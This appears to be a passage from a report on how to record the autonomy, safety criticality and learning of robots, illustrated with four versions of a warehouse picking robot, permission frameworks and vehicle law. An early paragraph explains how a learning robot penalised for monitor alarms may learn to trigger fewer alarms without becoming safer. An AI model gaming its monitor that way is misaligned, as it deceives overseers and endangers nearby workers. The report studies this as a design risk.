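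Monitoring keeps the safety case up to date. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) describes a safety argument for automated vehicles that must also show that the product will stay safe over future releases. The argument uses performance indicators to check whether its claims still hold. For version 4, the maker could keep counting protective stops and close approaches to people, as in a trial before delivery. Both counts can reveal a trend before anyone gets hurt.

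The monitoring software can become less reliable as the robot learns. According to *No Free Checker*, one kind of failure detector has a statistical guarantee that holds for a frozen policy but weakens if the policy trains against the detector. If a maker penalises version 4 for every alarm, the robot may therefore learn to set off fewer alarms without becoming any safer.

The logs also need enough detail. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), Salako and Muhammad consider a monitor that can fail by missing a danger or by intervening needlessly. They show that if the log records that the monitor failed but not which way, even an assessor who tries to be cautious can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. Interventions are also hard to judge, because nobody sees what would have happened without them. If version 4 stops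 and nobody gets hurt, analysts have to work out from data recorded before the stop whether the arm would have hit someone.

The maker can also separate learning from release. Version 4's robots could collect experience every day while a copy of the policy trains elsewhere, and the fleet could receive a tested version once a quarter. The fleet would work about 750,000 hours on each version, roughly what the conservative method requires if the maker can justify 90 per cent confidence in its engineering goal. The robots would improve more slowly, and the maker would have enough hours to support the target only shortly before replacing each version. But pickers would have to get used to a changed robot four times a year instead of every morning.

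## Recording autonomy, criticality and learning separately

Moving version 4 of the picking robot from nightly learning to quarterly releases greatly changes its safety case but not its autonomy level, because the robot works just as independently as before. Several proposals therefore replace the single level with a set of entries. ALFUS was an early attempt, but its three factors leave out both learning and safety criticality. Kim, Anthis and Sebo, in *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, observe that researchers in their field still rarely treat autonomy as having more than one dimension.

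### Capability and permission

Permission is what somebody has authorised a machine to do in a particular place, and it can be much narrower than the machine's capability. For example, a warehouse worker may know how to drive a forklift truck but not be allowed to.

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, grade capability and permission separately for software agents at the oil company ExxonMobil. Reviewers first assign a capability level from C1 to C5, which limits how much autonomy the agent may have. They then choose the autonomy level it is allowed, from A1 to A5, based on the possible damage, whether anyone can undo it and who is accountable.

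One agent finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. It could do the whole job from a stated goal (C4), but a person supervises it and approves important actions (A3), because a bad repair can corrupt data that other systems use. Another agent answers engineers' questions about oil wells. It can plan and carry out analyses (C3) but may only give advice (A2), partly because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down the well. If the company finds better ways to reverse data repairs, it can give the data agent more freedom without assessing its capability again.

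The rule that capability limits permission works less well for robots. Zheng and colleagues give isolated manufacturing systems as an example of C1, and C1 allows only A1, where a person starts every task. But version 1 of the picking robot could safely work a whole shift behind a fence because it can do so little.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) avoids this problem by treating autonomy as a design decision independent of capability. It proposes certificates that state the highest autonomy level for a particular software configuration and environment, and that need renewal when either changes. To find an agent's level, testers first run it without human help, then add help until it meets a target. Version 2 of the picking robot might meet its target only with someone on call to choose grasps for unfamiliar cartons. The test measures how much help the robot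 needs to finish its work, so it would not reveal that the robot passes too close to people.

Vehicle law in some countries already separates capability from permission. The Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport's *German Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes three steps for driverless vehicles. The federal motor transport authority first approves the vehicle. A regional authority or the motorway company then approves the area where it will operate. Finally, the vehicle is registered once its owner presents both approvals and proof of insurance.

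Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* bases authorisation on whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally in stated locations and circumstances. Instead of an SAE level, the authorisation must specify whether each feature has a "user-in-charge", how it is switched on and off, and where and when the vehicle can use it to drive itself. The government can suspend an authorisation while it investigates a suspected problem. It cannot grant any until Parliament has approved a statement of safety principles. The statement was still a draft in September 2026, when the transport technology association ITS UK responded to the consultation on it.

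### Authorising one robot for one task at one site

*ARC*, a September 2026 preprint from the company Wybe Labs, applies the distinction between capability and permission to robots. It proposes a safety test of the AI model, an independent assessment of the complete robot, and a separate authorisation for each combination of robot, class of task and site. The picking robot could hold one authorisation for fetching cartons in aisles 1 to 12 and a more restrictive one for the returns desk, where people hand it parcels. Wybe Labs writes that no existing framework had put this distinction into practice, which goes too far because Germany's law on driverless vehicles has done so since 2021.

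The autonomy levels run from A0 to A5: remote control, assisted execution, supervised task autonomy, conditional autonomy, limited high autonomy and open autonomy. No robot can obtain A5, because Wybe Labs thinks the available evidence cannot support it. Contact with people and the way the robot learns can lower the maximum further:

| Entry | Value | Highest autonomy level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contact | None, or only working near people and interacting with them | No special cap |
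| Contact | Physical assistance | A2, with live supervision |
| Contact | Clinical procedures | A1 |
| Learning | Frozen software | A4 |
| Learning | Gated updates, which the maker tests before release | A4 |
| Learning | On-site learning | A3 |
| Learning | Fleet learning | A2, unless each site gates the updates |

Versions 1, 2 and 3 of the picking robot could therefore reach A4. Version 4 could reach A3 if it learned only in its own warehouse, but only A2 if it shared what it learned with a fleet and the warehouse did not check the updates.

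The learning caps are a reasonable warning that old evidence may no longer apply, but they don't account for what the robot learns. A robot that learns only the best order for its picks gets the same cap as one that learns how fast to swing its arm, although the order of picks may not affect safety. Lowering the autonomy level also adds mainly human supervision, and people are bad at supervising automation. If version 4 learned from a fleet, a reliable limit on its arm speed would probably protect pickers better than a supervisor.

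An authorisation starts as provisional and becomes "earned" through supervised work. In an example for a robot that delivers meals in a care home, the robot starts at A2 and can move up to A3 when it meets four conditions:

- at least 400 supervised hours of this work at the site
- at most 0.25 interventions per 100 hours because of the robot's behaviour
- a score of at least 98 per cent for following the fallback procedure
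- no unresolved near miss or injury

In the fallback procedure, the robot secures any object it is holding, announces the problem, withdraws to a safe position, notifies the responsible person and waits. Securing the object first would help the picking robot when it has a carton halfway off a shelf. A minor injury or near miss suspends the authorisation automatically, and an injury that needs treatment revokes it.

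Wybe Labs describes its thresholds as "not empirically validated optima", and 400 hours of operation can prove little. The permitted rate allows one intervention in that time. If interventions occur at random, a robot that needs intervention at twice the permitted rate still has a 41 per cent chance of passing, while a robot at the limit has a 26 per cent chance of failing. If nobody is hurt in 400 hours, the 3/T rule shows only that injuries probably happen less than once in 133 hours. The threshold could detect a robot that needs constant intervention, but it cannot replace the evidence for the protective stop.

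California already uses a threshold of this kind for cars. According to The Robot Report, a robotaxi company has to log 50,000 autonomous miles with a safety driver before it can test without one, and another 50,000 before it can charge fares. A car that crashed at the human rate in the Waymo study, about four reportable crashes per million miles, would have only a one in five chance of a reportable crash in the first 50,000 miles.

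### Grading how well a claim is justified

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey that a robotics company and several universities published in July, proposes six levels for how well a robot's makers and operators can justify trusting it with a stated job. In shortened form, they are:

| Level | What the makers and operators can justify |
| --- | --- |
| T0 | Nothing yet, as with a prototype known only from selected demonstrations |
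| T1 | Narrow, largely predefined behaviour within independent physical limits, under continuous supervision |
| T2 | Selected skills, with monitoring and a person as the fallback |
| T3 | A complete task under validated conditions, with the robot asking for help before it becomes unsafe to continue |
| T4 | Several tasks or combinations of skills, with the robot handling foreseeable failures without immediate help |
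| T5 | Continued trust while tasks, software and conditions change, because a controlled process checks the changes |

A level applies to a particular combination of robot, task, environment, people in charge and evidence. Assessors consider five dimensions: capability, remaining risk, engineering safeguards, evidence, and control during use. The level cannot be higher than the weakest safety-critical dimension supports.

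A very general model can therefore rank low. Suppose a new robot can fold towels, pack bottles and follow spoken instructions, but nobody has tested how it fails near people and its maker has no procedure for checking updates. It would be at T2 at best. An industrial system that only stacks and wraps two sizes of box could reach T4 if its maker had tested it extensively and it could put down its load safely when a sensor failed.

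The level can also fall without any change to the robot, for example if monitoring stops or nobody resolves an incident. The survey leaves numerical thresholds to future standards for each field, so two assessors could reasonably disagree about whether the evidence is enough for T3.

According to the survey, its levels are not an autonomy scale, but their definitions include a good deal of autonomy. T1 describes predefined behaviour under supervision, T3 requires the robot to complete a task, and T4 requires it to cope without immediate help. Version 1 of the picking robot would probably be at T1 because it can do so little, even if its evidence were the best of the four. Version 3 could be at T3, since the survey's example of that level is a warehouse robot that picks and places tested kinds of objects in validated workspaces. An assessor who took the T level as a measure of evidence alone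 would rank these two versions in the wrong order.

### Records for the four picking robots

An assessor can record autonomy, criticality and learning separately. The records below assume that the laser scanner triggers the protective stop in every version and that people share the aisles with the robot all day. Version 4 changes its policy every night, and a separate monitor limits its speed. The integrity level applies to the protective stop and, in version 4, also to the speed limit.

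| Entry | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Function | Moves cartons along a taught path | Plans routes and picks cartons by written rules | Travels and picks by a learned policy | Travels and picks by a policy that keeps learning |
| Operating conditions | Aisle 1, one size of carton in fixed positions | Aisles 1 to 12, day shift, listed carton types | Aisles 1 to 12, day shift, tested carton types up to 8 kilograms | The same as version 3 |
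| Fallback | Stops and waits for the shift supervisor | Leaves the carton or stops, and calls the operator | Secures its load, stops and calls the operator | The same as version 3, and the maker can restore the last tested policy |
| Integrity level | d | d | d | e |
| What may change after release | The path, when a technician teaches a new one | The map and routes, but not the rules | Nothing until the maker issues a new version | The policy, but not the stop, speed limit or permitted area |
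| Evidence held | Stopping distances with a full load, and failure rates of the scanner and circuits | The same, with a review of the rules and tests of each carton type | The same as version 1, with picking tests of this policy and proof that it cannot bypass the stop | The same as version 3 for the stop, but only one shift's record for the current policy |

Version 4 has a higher integrity level because its arm may get faster. The speed limit could justify level d for the stop, but the argument would then depend on the limit, so it is simpler to build both the stop and the limit to level e.

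The table omits the autonomy level because the fallback row already names the person who has to respond. A buyer who wants a level can add one for each function and name the scale used.

Sometimes nobody can fill in an entry, and the blank is useful information. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) compares a conventional stop, which cuts the power, with the stop of a humanoid that has to keep its balance. The conventional stop reaches performance level e, with a calculated rate of about one dangerous failure in 690 million hours. The humanoid's stop depends on a wireless signal and the manufacturer's own balancing software, and nobody has established a failure rate for it. The humanoid's record would therefore have a blank for integrity level, whatever the robot's autonomy level.

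### Decisions that the record settles

A warehouse manager who knew only the autonomy level would treat versions 2, 3 and 4 alike. With the full records, the manager would answer several ordinary requests differently depending on the version.

If the manager wants to open aisle 13, where most of the stock is near the floor, version 2 needs a new map and a check that its rules cover the cartons. Versions 3 and 4 need new picking tests at that height, and the maker must repeat version 4's tests after later changes to the policy. The evidence for the stop still applies to all three versions if the floor, slope and loads are similar.

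When the maker offers a software update for version 3, the manager can see from the record that the picking tests apply only to the old policy. The evidence for the stop still holds if the update cannot affect the stop. For version 4, the record already includes the permitted nightly changes, so the manager needs to check whether anything else has changed.

The manager may also want to run the robots at night, when no operator is there. The fallback for all three versions includes calling the operator, so none of them can work at night with its current fallback. Version 2 could be authorised to leave unfamiliar cartons on the shelf until morning. Versions 3 and 4 may try to pick an unfamiliar carton without recognising that they need help, so their maker would first have to show that they can recognise when they need it.

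Replacing the laser scanner with a learned camera system would affect the integrity level, the evidence and possibly the approval route, but not the autonomy level. The manager would see the scanner listed in every version's evidence entry and know that the old evidence for detecting people no longer applied.

### What the extra entries cost

A record is harder to communicate than a level. The sample authorisation in *ARC* reads "A2/C1/E1/LM1 PROVISIONAL", where C, E and LM stand for contact, environment and learning mode. Even without the status, the codes allow 288 combinations, although the caps exclude many of them. A shift supervisor is unlikely to remember more than the first code. Zheng and colleagues limited their scales to five levels because lawyers and risk managers, as well as engineers, have to use them.

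Lawmakers also prefer categories that they can define in a few lines. *The Two Axes of Robot Classification* (2026), from the US think tank Foundation for American Innovation, recommends classifying robots on two independent axes, body and autonomy. A robot has low autonomy if it works out its own movements but people have specified the possible sequences of actions, and high autonomy if it generates new sequences. Versions 2, 3 and 4 would probably have low autonomy, because each follows an order list and a standard sequence for fetching a carton. The definitions are easy to put into a bill, but the scheme does not record learning or safety criticality.

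FAI also suggests that a law could cover any robot capable of running high-autonomy software. The four picking robots have identical hardware, so such a law would treat them alike, even version 1. That would suit a rule about exporting hardware but not one about supervision.

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* suggests a way to write several entries into law. It requires each authorisation to state the feature, place and user, rather than defining a category for every combination. A public register records the authorisations. A law on robots could similarly require makers to state what may change after release, without ranking the kinds of learning. Regulators would then have to read the records, which takes longer than checking a number.

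New grades can also be misread in the same way as the old ones. T2, T3 and T4 are called "partially", "conditionally" and "highly" trustworthy, names that closely resemble SAE's partial, conditional and high automation. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* prints the two scales side by side, with a warning that the levels are not equivalent. A salesperson could easily leave out the warning and present a Level 4 robot as T4.

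The code A3 means full autonomy to Kugele and colleagues, conditional autonomy in *ARC* and supervised action to Zheng and colleagues. A purchase contract should therefore describe the robot in words, such as "learns on site, changes its policy every night, cannot change its stop function", even if it also gives a code.
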